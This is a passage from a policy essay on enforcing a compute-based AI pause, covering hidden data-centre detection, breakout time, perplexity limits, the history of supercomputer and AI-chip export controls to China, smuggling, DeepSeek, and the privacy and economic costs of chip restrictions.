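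A training threshold also doesn't count the extra compute that reasoning models such as o1 use to answer questions. Epoch AI cites an estimate that early reasoning models improved as much on some science and mathematics tests as they would have with ten times the training compute. *The Closing Window* suggests that dangerous amounts of inference might need large clusters, which inspectors would already be watching. Whether they do depends on the model, and *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that better algorithms reduce the cost of inference about threefold a year.

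*The Closing Window* estimates that a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. It also notes that the parameters of the best open models take up about one terabyte. Thirteen H100s have enough memory to hold them, which is fewer than the 16 that MIRI's treaty would let people keep outside monitored sites.

### How small a hidden data centre can be

In *How to Catch a GPU*, Raymond Koopmanschap and Otto Barten of the nonprofit Existential Risk Observatory asked how small a hidden computing site must be to become impossible to detect. If dangerous models come to need much less compute, they expect efforts to find hidden sites to fail first, while production controls and the monitoring of known sites keep working.

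The table shows what outsiders could see of a site that nobody had deliberately disguised.

| Size in H100s | Power | Satellite and aerial images | Electricity records |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | Very large site, difficult to conceal | Few data centres use as much |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling equipment unusual for such a small building | Similar to smelters, cryptocurrency mines and several hundred other data centres |
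| 1,000 | 1 MW | Cooling equipment like that of a hospital or hotel | Similar to large supermarkets and cold stores |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Fits in a 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning | Similar to a very large number of ordinary businesses |

Satellite images work well for finding data centres with at least about 10,000 H100s. In one test, an automatic classifier recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four below that. Aircraft take sharper pictures but need permission to fly over the site. Getting electricity records requires help from the power company, and a site that generates its own power wouldn't appear in them.

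Monitoring the internet reveals little about training, because the traffic stays inside the building. Sensors that pick up vibration or noise have to be close to the site, so they can help check a suspected site but not search a country. Sales records, building permits and whistleblowers can reveal smaller sites, but smaller sites have fewer employees and leave fewer documents. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of about 20 million AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think much of the rest is traceable too, which would leave around a million chips untraced, more than three times the number Plan A expects governments to miss.

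*Is a pause enforceable?* concludes that a pause seems enforceable as long as a prohibited run needs more than about 10,000 H100s, but it can't rule out a run using 10,000 to 100,000 if the owner actively hides the site. The lower figure rests on a single public study, and intelligence agencies may be able to do better. It will also change as chips become more efficient, because a 10-megawatt site will then hold more computing power.

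By coincidence, a nine-month training run of 10^26 FLOP would also need about 10,000 H100s. The proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten reviewed set limits between 10^24 and 10^27 FLOP, which would take about 100 and 100,000 H100s to reach in the same time. MIRI's treaty has the lowest limit, so its inspectors could not rely on satellites to find small hidden sites and would depend on the treaty's other checks.

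A run of 4 × 10^27 FLOP, the earlier estimate for the largest runs of late 2026, takes nine months on about 420,000 H100s. The next table shows how long it would be before a smaller site could train an equally capable model in nine months, if nothing slowed algorithmic progress.

| Size of site | At 2-fold a year | At 3-fold | At 10-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 H100s | 2.1 years | 1.3 years | 7 months |
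| 10,000 H100s | 5.4 years | 3.4 years | 1.6 years |
| 1,000 H100s | 8.7 years | 5.5 years | 2.6 years |
| 8 H100s | 16 years | 10 years | 4.7 years |

So if a dangerous model needed as much compute as today's largest runs, satellites might stop being a reliable check after two to five years. The hardwired pause would last ten years on this measure only if methods improved by no more than about 1.45-fold a year, or 2.3-fold if a dangerous model needed 100 times as much compute. Both rates are below almost all the central estimates above, so a pause that long would probably need restrictions on research, better ways to find chips, or a cap that itself slowed progress considerably. *The Closing Window* also predicts that restraining AI for more than a few months would require some limits on research.

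### Setting a pause by breakout time

Some advocates of a pause think governments should base the limit on breakout time, which is how long a violator would need to get from permitted AI to dangerous AI. The idea comes from the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, which aimed to keep the country at least a year away from having enough material for a bomb. If the breakout time is longer than other countries need to notice and respond, they can stop a violation before it becomes dangerous.

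A pause just below the danger level might not hold for long. Suppose a dangerous model takes 10^27 FLOP to train. A hidden site with 10,000 H100s would need about eight years, but one with 100,000 would need only about nine and a half months. A tenfold gain in training efficiency would shorten the time as much as having ten times as many chips. The models that already exist when the pause begins also matter, because a developer can use them to speed up research or build on one of them instead of starting from scratch.

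One version of the proposal aims for a breakout time of two to three years, in the hope that the actual time will be at least one year. Governments could reach this target by allowing fewer chips, permitting only weaker models, or both. If someone published a better training method, governments would tighten the limit, perhaps by ordering companies to delete their strongest models.

It makes sense to include the response time when choosing a limit, but the nuclear comparison is weak in some respects. Inspectors can weigh uranium and know roughly how much a bomb needs, but nobody knows how much compute a dangerous model needs or how much faster research will go with better AI. Verifying that a model has been deleted is also an unsolved problem, according to *The Closing Window*, because ordinary training leaves copies on many chips. A government could lower the chip limit after a discovery,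 but it couldn't be sure of removing existing models.

### Limiting capability instead of compute

OpenAI has proposed limiting what models can do, and such a limit wouldn't need constant revision as training became more efficient. Pachocki wants developers to agree on limits based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. At each point in a test document, the model gives a probability to every possible next token. Log-perplexity is the average negative logarithm of the probabilities it gave to the tokens that actually came next. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, a score of 0.91 means the model typically gave the right token a probability of about 40%, and 0.76 means about 47%. OpenAI measures this on a fixed sample of company code that it keeps out of training, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed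 limit*.

Developers would promise not to go below an agreed score until they could monitor their models well enough, and would then agree on the next limit. Free Press Journal reports that Pachocki expects new capabilities at scores between 0.68 and 0.70 but doesn't know what they will be. Pachocki also thinks AI could help produce rapid advances in training methods as soon as 2027, which would quickly make a compute threshold obsolete. A week later, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* supported the plan and said the test for passing the first limit should be whether people can still monitor the models.

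A perplexity limit would cover a model that reached the same score with a tenth of the compute, which a compute threshold might miss. For this reason, a staff member of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, called perplexity a much better basis for pacing than compute alone (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*), though they weren't sure it was the right measure.

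Mint's *Explained* lists several problems that Pachocki admits. Companies use different training data and test sets, so their scores are hard to compare. A score doesn't correspond to any particular task. Most importantly, reasoning makes models much more capable without improving their perplexity, so a company could stay within the limit and keep making its models more dangerous through post-training. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic raised similar objections in December 2026. He published Anthropic's scores and offered to work with OpenAI, but argued that companies could easily game the measure and that limiting it would push them towards more reinforcement learning.

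OpenAI wants to use perplexity alongside other tests, which could cover some of what it misses. But any limit on capability requires access to the model. Inspectors could run a secret test document through a cooperating company's models. They would still have to look for chips to find a company or government that doesn't cooperate.

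## What past and present controls on computer hardware have achieved

No government has capped the world's AI computing, but the United States has restricted exports of fast computers for decades. It first tried to keep them from the Soviet bloc and from weapons designers elsewhere, and since October 2022 it has tried to keep AI chips from China. Both times, officials had to distinguish restricted machines from ordinary ones, as they would for a compute cap, and companies found ways around the restrictions.

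### A speed limit that ordinary computers kept passing

Controlling supercomputer exports was fairly simple at first. Until the 1990s there were only a few supercomputers and American companies made almost all of them, according to *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006). CoCom, a committee of Western allies, had restricted technology sales to the Soviet bloc since 1949. In 1984 the United States and Japan, the two main makers of supercomputers, agreed to coordinate sales to other countries too.

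The rules measured speed in MTOPS, or millions of theoretical operations per second. Exporters calculated this from a computer's design instead of timing a real program. GAO's *Export Controls* (2000), a review by congressional auditors, found that the result depended mostly on the processor's clock rate and ignored the speed of the computer's memory and connections. Two machines with the same rating could differ twofold in real performance.

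The limits also failed to keep up with the computers on sale. Until 1993, exporters needed a licence for anything above 12.5 MTOPS, about the speed of a $1,000 home PC, according to HPC Select News' *Clinton Dramatically Raises Export Standard for Supers* (1993). After six weeks of lobbying by computer companies, President Clinton raised the limit to 194 MTOPS, which was expected to free $24 billion of exports from licensing.

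From 1996, US export rules sorted countries into four tiers. China, Russia, India and Israel were in the third, where the US raised the limit on computer performance for civilian buyers five times in six years.

| Date announced | Speed above which civilian buyers in China needed a licence |
|---|---|
| October 1995 | 7,000 MTOPS |
| July 1999 | 12,300 MTOPS |
| February 2000 | 20,000 MTOPS |
| August 2000 | 28,000 MTOPS |
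| January 2001 | 85,000 MTOPS |
| January 2002 | 190,000 MTOPS |

By 2004 a new desktop computer reached 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS, so many desktops would have needed a licence under the 1996 limit. The White House's *Export Controls on Computers* (1999) explained one increase in the limit by saying that companies would soon sell tens of thousands of machines as fast as those the White House had called "high performance" four years earlier. It added that the security agencies had found "no definitive line" between computing power that was useful to an army and computing power that wasn't.

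### The desktop computer that became a "weapon"

Apple launched the Power Mac G4, an ordinary if expensive desktop computer, on 31 August 1999. The 450-megahertz version was rated at 2,775 MTOPS (millions of theoretical operations per second). Apple boasted in advertisements that the US government had classified a personal computer as a weapon for the first time. Tom's Hardware's *Apple made marketing gold from the export ban on Power Mac G4* describes a ban on sales to 50 countries.

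Both descriptions are exaggerated. The law covered any product that might add to a country's military potential, and nobody classified the G4 as a weapon, according to TechJunkie's *Was Apple's 1999 Power Mac G4 Really Classified as a Weapon?* Four weeks before the launch, a rule in the Federal Register (1999) had raised the limit for civilian buyers in third-tier countries to 12,300 MTOPS. But exporters still had to give ten days' notice before selling anything above 2,000 MTOPS to those countries, and officials could then demand a licence. So most buyers there probably faced a delay rather than a ban, although military buyers needed a licence.

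The government had announced in July that it would raise the notice level to 6,500 MTOPS, but the law gave Congress six months to review the change. In the meantime, Apple launched a computer that exceeded the existing level. An international compute cap could take even longer to revise. It would also need to be lowered over time, because a cap that rises whenever ordinary machines reach it no longer limits anything.

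### What the official reviews found

GAO concluded in 2000 that the controls were ineffective, mainly because buyers could connect many unrestricted computers into a cluster. Such clusters had reached 70,000 MTOPS when the limit for a single machine was 28,000. Clemson University and a research centre in India, a third-tier country, had each built one from ordinary PCs. Experts at Los Alamos National Laboratory told GAO that people all over the world could build a cluster, but that running one was harder and took a lot of manual work.

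An earlier review, GAO's *Export Controls* (1998), said the government had loosened the rules too soon in 1996, relying on a Stanford University study that lacked evidence for its claim that fast computers had become uncontrollable. After the change, the number of licences fell by almost 90%, and American machines reached nuclear weapons complexes in Russia and China, according to the Senate Subcommittee on International Security, Proliferation, and Federal Services. These cases might suggest that stricter rules would have worked for a few more years, but they don't show that any rule could have dealt with clusters.

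Enforcement sometimes worked after a computer had reached its buyer. A Hong Kong distributor sold a Sun Microsystems computer to a Chinese military institute without a licence in 1997, and it was back in the United States by November. Russia obtained 16 IBM computers for a nuclear weapons site and moved them to a commercial centre only after two years of negotiations. By 2002 the Commerce Department had a backlog of about 700 inspections, and Chinese authorities had refused access to some of the more advanced machines.

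It's less clear whether the controls slowed anyone's weapons programme. McLoughlin and Fergusson attribute some of the backwardness of Soviet technology to CoCom, but central planning would probably have held it back anyway. In the 1990s the US government hardly tried to find out. GAO counted 172 military uses for computers below the new limit in 2000, and the president's report to Congress discussed only 22 of them.

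The failure of the old rules is a serious warning against defining dangerous machines by the speed of a single device. It is less relevant to a limit on the total number of AI chips, because clustered chips would still count towards that limit. AI training also needs much faster links between machines than most scientific work did in the 1990s, so a cluster of office PCs is a much worse substitute today.

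### How the rules for China define an AI chip

The October 2022 rules restricted chips that had a total processing performance (TPP) above 4,800 and could also exchange more than 600 gigabytes per second with other chips. Regulators calculate TPP by multiplying the number of operations a chip performs per second, in trillions, by the number of bits in each number it operates on. An H100 performs 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is 15,832.

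Nvidia stayed under the second limit by selling Chinese customers versions of its chips with slower links. The A800 and H800 did arithmetic as fast as the A100 and H100 but exchanged data at only 400 gigabytes per second. A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) dropped the condition about links, so a TPP of 4,800 was enough for a chip to need a licence. It also added lower limits that depended on performance density, or TPP divided by the area of the chip, so that companies couldn't avoid the rules by selling several small chips in place of one large one.

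| Chip | TPP | Links (gigabytes per second) | Position for sales to China |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | Restricted since 2022 |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | Allowed until October 2023 |
| H100 | 15,832 | 900 | Restricted since 2022 |
| H800 | 15,832 | 400 | Allowed until October 2023 |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | Allowed until April 2025, then by licence |
| H200 | 15,832 | 900 | Case-by-case review since January 2026 |
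| RTX 4090 (gaming) | 5,285 | No dedicated links | Restricted since October 2023 |
| RTX 4090 D (gaming) | About 4,700 | No dedicated links | Allowed |

Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, again fell just below the lowest limit that applied to it, a TPP of 2,400. It had only 15% of the H100's arithmetic speed, but its memory was about 20% faster, which makes it a rough, accidental test of the inference-only chip. Chinese companies wanted it because it was good at running models, but they could also train with it. A training run of 10^26 FLOP in nine months would take about 70,000 H20s, compared with 10,500 H100s, and analysts expected Nvidia to deliver about a million H20s in 2024. Slower arithmetic makes training more expensive but doesn't prevent it unless governments also limit the number of chips.

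The 2023 rules exempted most gaming cards, because they left out chips that weren't designed or marketed for data centres unless their total processing performance (TPP) reached 4,800. The RTX 4090 was just above this threshold, so Nvidia made the RTX 4090 D, which is about a tenth slower, for Chinese gamers. The rules therefore affected only consumers who wanted the fastest card.

Laptops are still well below the limit. One that performs 40 trillion 8-bit operations per second has a TPP of 320, a fifteenth of the limit. If laptops improved by 30% a year, they would reach it in about ten years, and regulators would face the same choice as in the 1990s between raising the limit and restricting machines that ordinary people buy.

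### What the January 2026 rule requires

The government then began to loosen the rules. In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to China in return for 25% of the proceeds, according to JD Supra (2026). The H200 has more memory than the H100 and the same arithmetic performance, which gives it almost seven times the TPP of the H20.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this decision into effect on 15 January. Officials would now consider each application individually, rather than refuse it by default, for chips with a total processing performance below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips exceed these limits.

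To get this treatment, an exporter has to meet several conditions. The total computing power of each type of chip it sends to China can't exceed half of what it has sold to American customers. The Chinese buyer must check its own customers' identities to keep military users from renting the chips. An independent American laboratory must test at least a sample of the chips in each shipment to confirm their speed.

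Scott Alexander cites the identity checks and laboratory tests as early examples of the rules that Plan A would need. They apply only to exporters who want a licence to sell chips to China under the new policy, and the rule that introduced them made those sales easier. The laboratory tests check what a chip can do before it leaves the country, which doesn't help anyone find it later.

Between December 2025 and May 2026, US officials approved 879,000 H200s and similar AMD chips for export to China, out of 3.4 million that companies had requested, according to licence figures that the House Foreign Affairs Committee released in November 2026 (Outlook India, *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China*, 2026). Tencent had approval for 150,000 of them. At the rate assumed earlier, 879,000 chips working together could complete a run of 4 × 10^27 FLOP in about four and a half months. But Jeffrey Kessler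 of the Commerce Department said in July that very few had shipped, and Nvidia has since stopped shipping H200s to China.

### The rules in force in December 2026

Chinese companies could also rent chips abroad. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November, restricts this for the first time. Chips need a licence to go to any data centre in the world that provides more than 12 million TPP to companies with headquarters in China or about 20 other countries. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), linked data centres count together towards this limit, and a data centre that already has the chips needs permission if it later starts serving such companies.

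The US rule on remote access to AI chips abroad has a threshold of 12 million TPP (total processing performance), which is about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). In nine months, 750 H100s could complete about 7 × 10^24 FLOP, more than DeepSeek used to train R1. The rule would therefore prevent Chinese companies from renting enough computing power to train a frontier model, but they could still rent enough to train a useful one.

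The rule closes some other gaps. It requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where officials see a high risk of smuggling, but exempts American companies. It also makes exporters, data centres and chip factories investigate who owns their customers. This ownership check is much closer to the general identity check in Plan A than anything in the January rule. The rule exempts systems that recommend products or posts, so officials will sometimes have to find out what the chips are being used for as well as who is using them.

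Most of the rule's effects are still to come. Data centres with Chinese customers have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence or stop serving them. But the research firm SemiAnalysis has already counted $12.58 billion of cloud business that companies delayed or cancelled after the rule came out, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026).

The United States also restricts what China needs to make its own chips. It limited exports of chipmaking equipment in 2022 and added high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory in AI chips, in December 2024. According to Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls* (2026), the much broader AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have sorted the world into three tiers. The Trump administration never enforced the rule and has formally withdrawn it.

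### How much hardware China has

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* found that in March 2025 the United States had about 75% of the computing power of the systems it surveyed, and China about 15%. These shares are approximate, because the survey covered only a fraction of the world's AI chips and Chinese owners may be more secretive. The gap between the two countries' leading companies is probably larger. The Institute for Progress estimates that the top American AI developers have about 16 times as much computing power as the top Chinese ones, even counting what the Chinese companies rent abroad, according to a December 2026 article in the newsletter ChinaTalk.

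Smuggling has been substantial. The Center for a New American Security estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a central estimate of 140,000. SemiAnalysis now thinks that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have reached the country, according to AIAIAI.FYI. If each H100 uses 1,000 to 1,400 watts, including cooling, 1.5 gigawatts could power 1.1 to 1.5 million of them. The actual number of chips may be lower because newer ones use more power, but those also compute more per watt.

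Even the lower figure is more than three times Plan A's estimate of 300,000 chips that governments would miss. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because China's government had no reason to help the United States find the chips, whereas under Plan A both countries would be looking. But it suggests that registering chips when they are sold isn't enough if nobody checks where they go next.

Chinese factories have not filled the gap. Kessler told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei, the leading Chinese designer, would make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. Bloomberg later reported that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its 910C chips in 2026, roughly twice as many as in 2025, so Kessler's figure may have been too low. Either figure is small next to the world's 20 million or so AI chips. Some of Huawei's chips also contained parts that TSMC had made in Taiwan for an intermediary without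 knowing they were for Huawei.

Companies applied to send 3.4 million foreign chips to China in six months, which is further evidence of a shortage. The chips would cost about $115 billion at the H100's release price, so some applications were probably speculative. But companies would hardly have asked for so many if domestic chips were plentiful and just as good. Chinese analysts expect demand for cheap AI services to speed up the shift to domestic chips, although frontier training remains a problem (Tao, 2026, *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives*).

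### How far behind Chinese models are

ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese models are six to seven months behind American ones, based mainly on Epoch AI's average of about seven months, which is measured from public release dates. The true gap is probably about two months longer, according to ChinaTalk, because American companies often use their best models internally for months before releasing them. But the best open-weight models are Chinese, and they have recently lagged by only about four months, so the gap may have narrowed.

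Chinese developers would be further behind if they couldn't follow American work. They train their models on the outputs of American ones (distillation), buy training data after its price has fallen, and avoid research that others have shown to be a dead end. In September 2026 Anthropic accused Alibaba of a distillation campaign involving 151 million exchanges with its models. The Institute for Progress estimates that the American lead in compute should put American developers about 13 months ahead, and that distillation closes about half of that gap. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese developers would be 13 to 14 months behind if they didn't follow American work.

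The 13 months fit the figures used earlier. If effective compute at the frontier grows fifteenfold a year, a 16-fold advantage equals just over 12 months of growth.

The export controls didn't cause all of this. American companies would probably have bought more chips than Chinese ones anyway, because they had more money and an earlier start. If the controls account for a fourfold difference in compute, they would have delayed Chinese developers by about six months, or perhaps three after allowing for the benefits of following the leaders. Nobody knows how much of the difference the controls caused, but it would be hard to derive a delay of several years from these numbers.

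### Two ways to read DeepSeek

People who argue that the controls failed usually cite DeepSeek's models. DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1, a reasoning model based on it, a month later. R1 performed about as well as OpenAI's o1, which had come out four months before. DeepSeek reported that the main training run for V3 took 2.8 million chip-hours on 2,048 H800s, at a rental cost of under $6 million. Investors concluded that AI needed fewer chips than they had thought, and Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in a day.

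The training run shows that the 2022 limit on links was badly chosen. V3 took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, so each H800 sustained about 3.3 × 10^14 FLOP/s, not much less than the rate assumed for an H100 in the earlier examples. With extra effort and some loss of speed, DeepSeek's engineers worked around the slower links by setting aside 20 of the 132 processing units on each chip to manage communication and designing the model so that each token involved only a few servers.

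DeepSeek bought H800s while they were legal, so its success is better evidence of the gap in the 2022 rules than of what happens when a company can't get good chips. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that money had never been the company's problem, but the bans on advanced chips were. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that DeepSeek had tried to train R1's successor on Huawei chips, failed, and gone back to Nvidia's. When it released V3.2 in December 2025, DeepSeek wrote that the model had less world knowledge than the leading closed models because it was trained with less compute.

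On this second reading, the controls did constrain DeepSeek, which made up part of the loss through efficiency. The shortage of chips may have encouraged its engineers to economise. But ChinaTalk doubts that a company with few chips will find better methods faster than one with many, since the company with more chips can run more experiments. It can also adopt any method the other company publishes, and DeepSeek published its methods.

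The second reading seems more accurate. If efficiency had made up for the shortage, Chinese developers should have caught up by now, and they wouldn't still want so many American chips. But a delay of a few months is much less than many supporters of the controls hoped for, and those who mainly wanted to keep current capabilities out of China have reason to call the controls a failure.

### From one country to the whole world

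A global limit looks stronger than these controls in most of the ways they differ. Chinese developers made up perhaps half of their lag by following a frontier that kept advancing in the United States. They would have no advancing frontier to follow if the limit applied to everyone. Smugglers bought their chips from companies that could legally sell or use them by the million, and that supply would shrink every year under a production ban like the hardwired pause.

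China's difficulty in making its own chips is also encouraging for supporters of a pause. China is rich and determined, has a large electronics industry, and has had four years and strong reasons to replace Nvidia, but it still falls well short. So a government that secretly left an agreement would probably need years to build its own supply of advanced chips, as long as the makers of chipmaking equipment and memory refused to help.

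The record is much less informative about controlling existing chips. Every plan for a pause depends on countries counting, handing over or switching off machines they already own, which export controls never required. Export controls also never had to stop a government from training models in its own data centres, so they provide no evidence on whether inspectors would catch a government doing so.

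The rules have also changed often. The United States tightened them in 2023 and 2024, allowed the H20 again in 2025, opened sales of the H200 in January 2026, and closed the rental market in November. Computer companies lobbied successfully for looser limits in 1993, when $24 billion of exports was at stake, and the AI industry now has far more to lose. A ten-year pause would have to survive at least two American presidential elections and any changes in China, while neither government could be sure the other would stay committed.

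## What the restrictions would cost in money, privacy and political power

Even a limit that worked might do more harm than good. It would cost money, but many critics worry more about privacy and about who would control the world's AI chips. thedavidsj, who played a leading role in advising the US government on AI chip export controls, argues in *Draconian measures can increase the risk of irrevocable catastrophe* that strict control of computing could lead to a permanent dictatorship, which might be worse than having no future at all. Scott Alexander, who contributed some of Plan A's text, thinks the plan's rules would mostly mean more paperwork for a few large companies.

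### Whether AI chips are like uranium

thedavidsj argues that controlling AI chips would intrude on privacy more than existing uranium controls, which supporters of chip controls often cite as a precedent. Large quantities of uranium have only two main uses, bombs and electricity, so inspectors can check that nobody is diverting it to bombs without learning anything about the people who use the electricity. AI chips have many legitimate uses, so an inspector looking for dangerous ones has to examine what customers are doing. thedavidsj spent months looking for a technique that would identify only the dangerous work and keep the rest private, and concluded that there probably isn't one.

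Sastry and colleagues use the uranium comparison themselves, likening a data centre to an enrichment plant and a chip to one of its centrifuges. Chips should be easier to control in one respect, because a single company dominates some steps in chipmaking, while each of the sensitive goods on the nuclear suppliers' list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. But chips aren't radioactive, so border officials can't detect them as easily. Nuclear controls also took decades and several crises to develop. Published models have no real nuclear equivalent, because someone can download a model without needing the chips that trained it, whereas a bomb design is not enough to build a bomb without uranium.

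The comparison with a power station works better for some rules than for others. To enforce a limit on the number of chips, inspectors only have to count them. Chips with one model's parameters built in would fit the comparison even better, since inspectors could confirm that the chips can't train anything and then ignore how people use them. Enforcement is harder when programmable chips are allowed to do only some kinds of work, as under Plan A. Even then, recognising a large training run is easier than recognising every dangerous use of AI, and the classifiers that Ansari describes show some promise. thedavidsj's objection is therefore strong against policing what people do with AI, but weaker against a cap on training.

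thedavidsj doesn't oppose all controls, and considers some export restrictions and identity checks on customers justifiable.

### Whether AI chips are like Xanax

Alexander uses US controls on medicines to argue that strict regulation needn't be expensive or oppressive. In Astral Codex Ten, he notes that a 30-day supply of Xanax costs $14 despite the registration and inspection. He guesses that Plan A's rules would raise the price of AI chips by "a few percent". He says the price of a given amount of computing falls by 30% a year, so a 5% increase would set buyers back by less than two months. His main estimate is that making AI chips would go from about as annoying as the average US industry to among the most annoying 5%, though his own first guess was the most annoying 25%.

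These figures cover registration and inspection. Plan A would also cap the growth of computing and robots, which could cost far more. *Plan A by AI 2040*, a review of the scenario, quotes the scenario's figures for 2032, when the United States may have up to 80 million robots and the equivalent of 5 billion H100s. Companies are so eager for more that a permit for one robot costs about $200,000. The reviewer expects an even higher price and significantly slower growth. The permit money would help pay for a dividend to citizens, but companies would still have to do without the robots and chips they couldn't get permits for.

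Alexander describes how medicine regulation also burdens users. Pharmacies must enter each sale in a database that every doctor in the state can search. Doctors fill in more forms, patients often miss prescriptions because something goes wrong, and some medicines occasionally run short. A similar system for AI would record what each customer used, which is close to what thedavidsj fears. Plan A doesn't go that far for most uses, but the medicine comparison isn't evidence that regulating factories leaves the public unaffected.

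### What readers objected to

Alexander also repeats a story about technology executives who predict world dictatorship when someone suggests regulating them like egg or milk producers. A reader asked which agreement lets the United States inspect Chinese dairy farms. Because Plan A depends on rivals inspecting each other, the reader thought nuclear treaties were a better comparison, and pointed out that governments abandon those treaties when they become inconvenient. This is a serious objection to the claim that the rules are ordinary, though it concerns whether they would last more than whether they would be oppressive.

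Readers also argued about whether the law could separate AI chips from other chips. A supporter noted that US food officials tolerate an average of three rodent hairs in 100 grams of apple butter but not four, so an arbitrary line can work well. A critic replied that chip companies, unlike apple butter makers, earn more by getting as close to the line as possible. Nvidia did this with the A800 and the H20. Officials then have to move the line, and the critic expected them to move it much further each time.

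Some hobbyists build powerful home computers from old server parts, which become affordable after a few years. Under Plan A, nearly all AI chips would stay at licensed sites, so hobbyists couldn't buy them second-hand. This loss would affect few people, but it would matter a great deal to them.

One reader, generally sympathetic to chip rules, argued that bans become oppressive when many people want the forbidden thing and sympathise with those who break the rule. People evade the ban, officials respond with more surveillance, and people find new ways to evade that. If hardly anyone wants the thing, the ban succeeds and people move on. The reader expected rules on chips to cause little of this escalation, because chip factories are few and easy to inspect. A ban on open-weight models would be much riskier, because private users, companies and even governments want AI that nobody else can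 switch off. By the same reasoning, limits on laptops or spreadsheets would be worse still, since almost everyone would have a reason to evade them.

### What each kind of restriction would cost

The table compares four levels of restriction. Hardly anyone has published estimates of the costs, so most entries describe them without giving figures.

| | AI chips | Ordinary computers | General software | Rules inside labs |
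|---|---|---|---|---|
| People affected | Chip makers, data centres and their customers | Nearly everyone | Programmers and spreadsheet users | Frontier companies and their staff |
| Price | "A few percent" more per chip for registration; no estimate for a production cap | A temporary tax under Plan A's fallback; no estimate | No estimate; the earlier example needs one full-time reviewer per programmer | No estimate; one proposal leaves 5% of compute for making models more capable |
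| Privacy | Depends on whether inspectors can see customers' work | Possible checks on which programs people run at home | Reviewers read people's unfinished code | Inspectors read internal messages and code |
| Science and gaming | Dearer computing for some research; little effect on games | Slower or locked machines | Delays to new programs and games | Little direct effect |
| Open-weight models | Plan A bans new ones | Harder to run at home | Reviewers could block them | Companies could still publish them, unless another rule forbade it |
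| Benefits delayed | Superintelligence by ten years under Plan A | Some existing benefits lost as well | All new software | No estimate |

Rules on AI chips affect far fewer machines than the other hardware rules. Sastry and colleagues estimate that data-centre AI chips made up less than 1% of the advanced chips produced in 2022, and fewer than 1 in 400,000 of all chips. The share is probably higher now because sales have grown so much. But the chips are expensive. If governments phased out all 20 million or so AI chips and compensated the owners at the H100's release price, they would pay about $680 billion. This is probably too high, because many of the chips were cheaper or have lost value, but it gives a rough idea of what the hardwired pause might cost, excluding lost business.

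The effect on science depends mainly on where governments set the limit. Sastry and colleagues say that Google DeepMind trained AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, with less than 10^23 FLOP. A cap at 10^26 FLOP would not affect such models, but MIRI's treaty would require approval for many models trained with roughly as much compute as AlphaFold 2. Officials might also want stricter rules for some sciences. Because models trained mainly on biological sequences might help someone design a weapon, President Biden's executive order set their reporting threshold at 10^23 FLOP, a thousandth of the general one.

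A limit on chips could make computing more expensive for researchers even if it exempted their work. Bornstein and Bedi observe in *AI Cap-and-Trade* (2026) that the cost of compute has already marginalised academics and smaller companies. These groups would suffer most if they had to bid against large companies for a fixed supply. A government could reserve some of the supply for universities, but officials would then have to decide whose research deserved it.

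Gamers would hardly notice a rule on AI chips, but restrictions on ordinary computers could affect them. One reader suggested that graphics cards might run only code that a distributor such as the online store Steam had approved. Others replied that this would hurt independent developers, who sell games outside the big stores and constantly test their own graphics code.

The AI Futures Project proposes delaying superintelligence by ten years, which might be the largest drawback of the restrictions. Nobody seems to have estimated how many people would die during the delay from diseases that superintelligence might have cured. The project's founder, Daniel Kokotajlo, thinks AI would still change life quickly in those years. According to Rodriguez and Cox, he believes that even today's AI would transform society as much as the internet did, over about 20 years, and that economic growth in the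 Plan A scenario reaches about 85% by 2032–33. He still puts the chance of a total catastrophe under the plan at roughly 15%.

Séb Krier, an AI policy researcher and critic of the plan, doubts that growth will reach even 50% in 2032. If he is right, a pause would sacrifice less growth, but the danger it guards against might also be further away.

### How private AI would be under Plan A

Plan A would put almost all AI work in data centres where governments could monitor the data passing through the cables. One critic, to whom Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project replied, warned that this would make it technically trivial to read nearly everything people did with AI. Because the plan expects almost every business and politician to rely on AI, the critic compared the arrangement to giving governments access to every file on everyone's computer.

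The plan does include zero data retention, meaning an AI company doesn't store its customers' questions or the answers. But companies could fully guarantee this only for models behind the frontier, running on the equivalent of at most 100,000 H100s worldwide. They could offer a weaker, probabilistic guarantee on the equivalent of another 100 million H100s, and no guarantee on 100 billion. If the world used all of these allowances, only about a millionth of its AI computing would be fully private.

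That might still be enough for a lot of ordinary conversation. At 10^15 FLOP per reply, as in the earlier example, 100,000 H100s running at a tenth of their rated 16-bit speed could produce almost 900 million replies a day. But the same chips could do little for companies whose AI agents work all day, and those companies may have the most valuable secrets.

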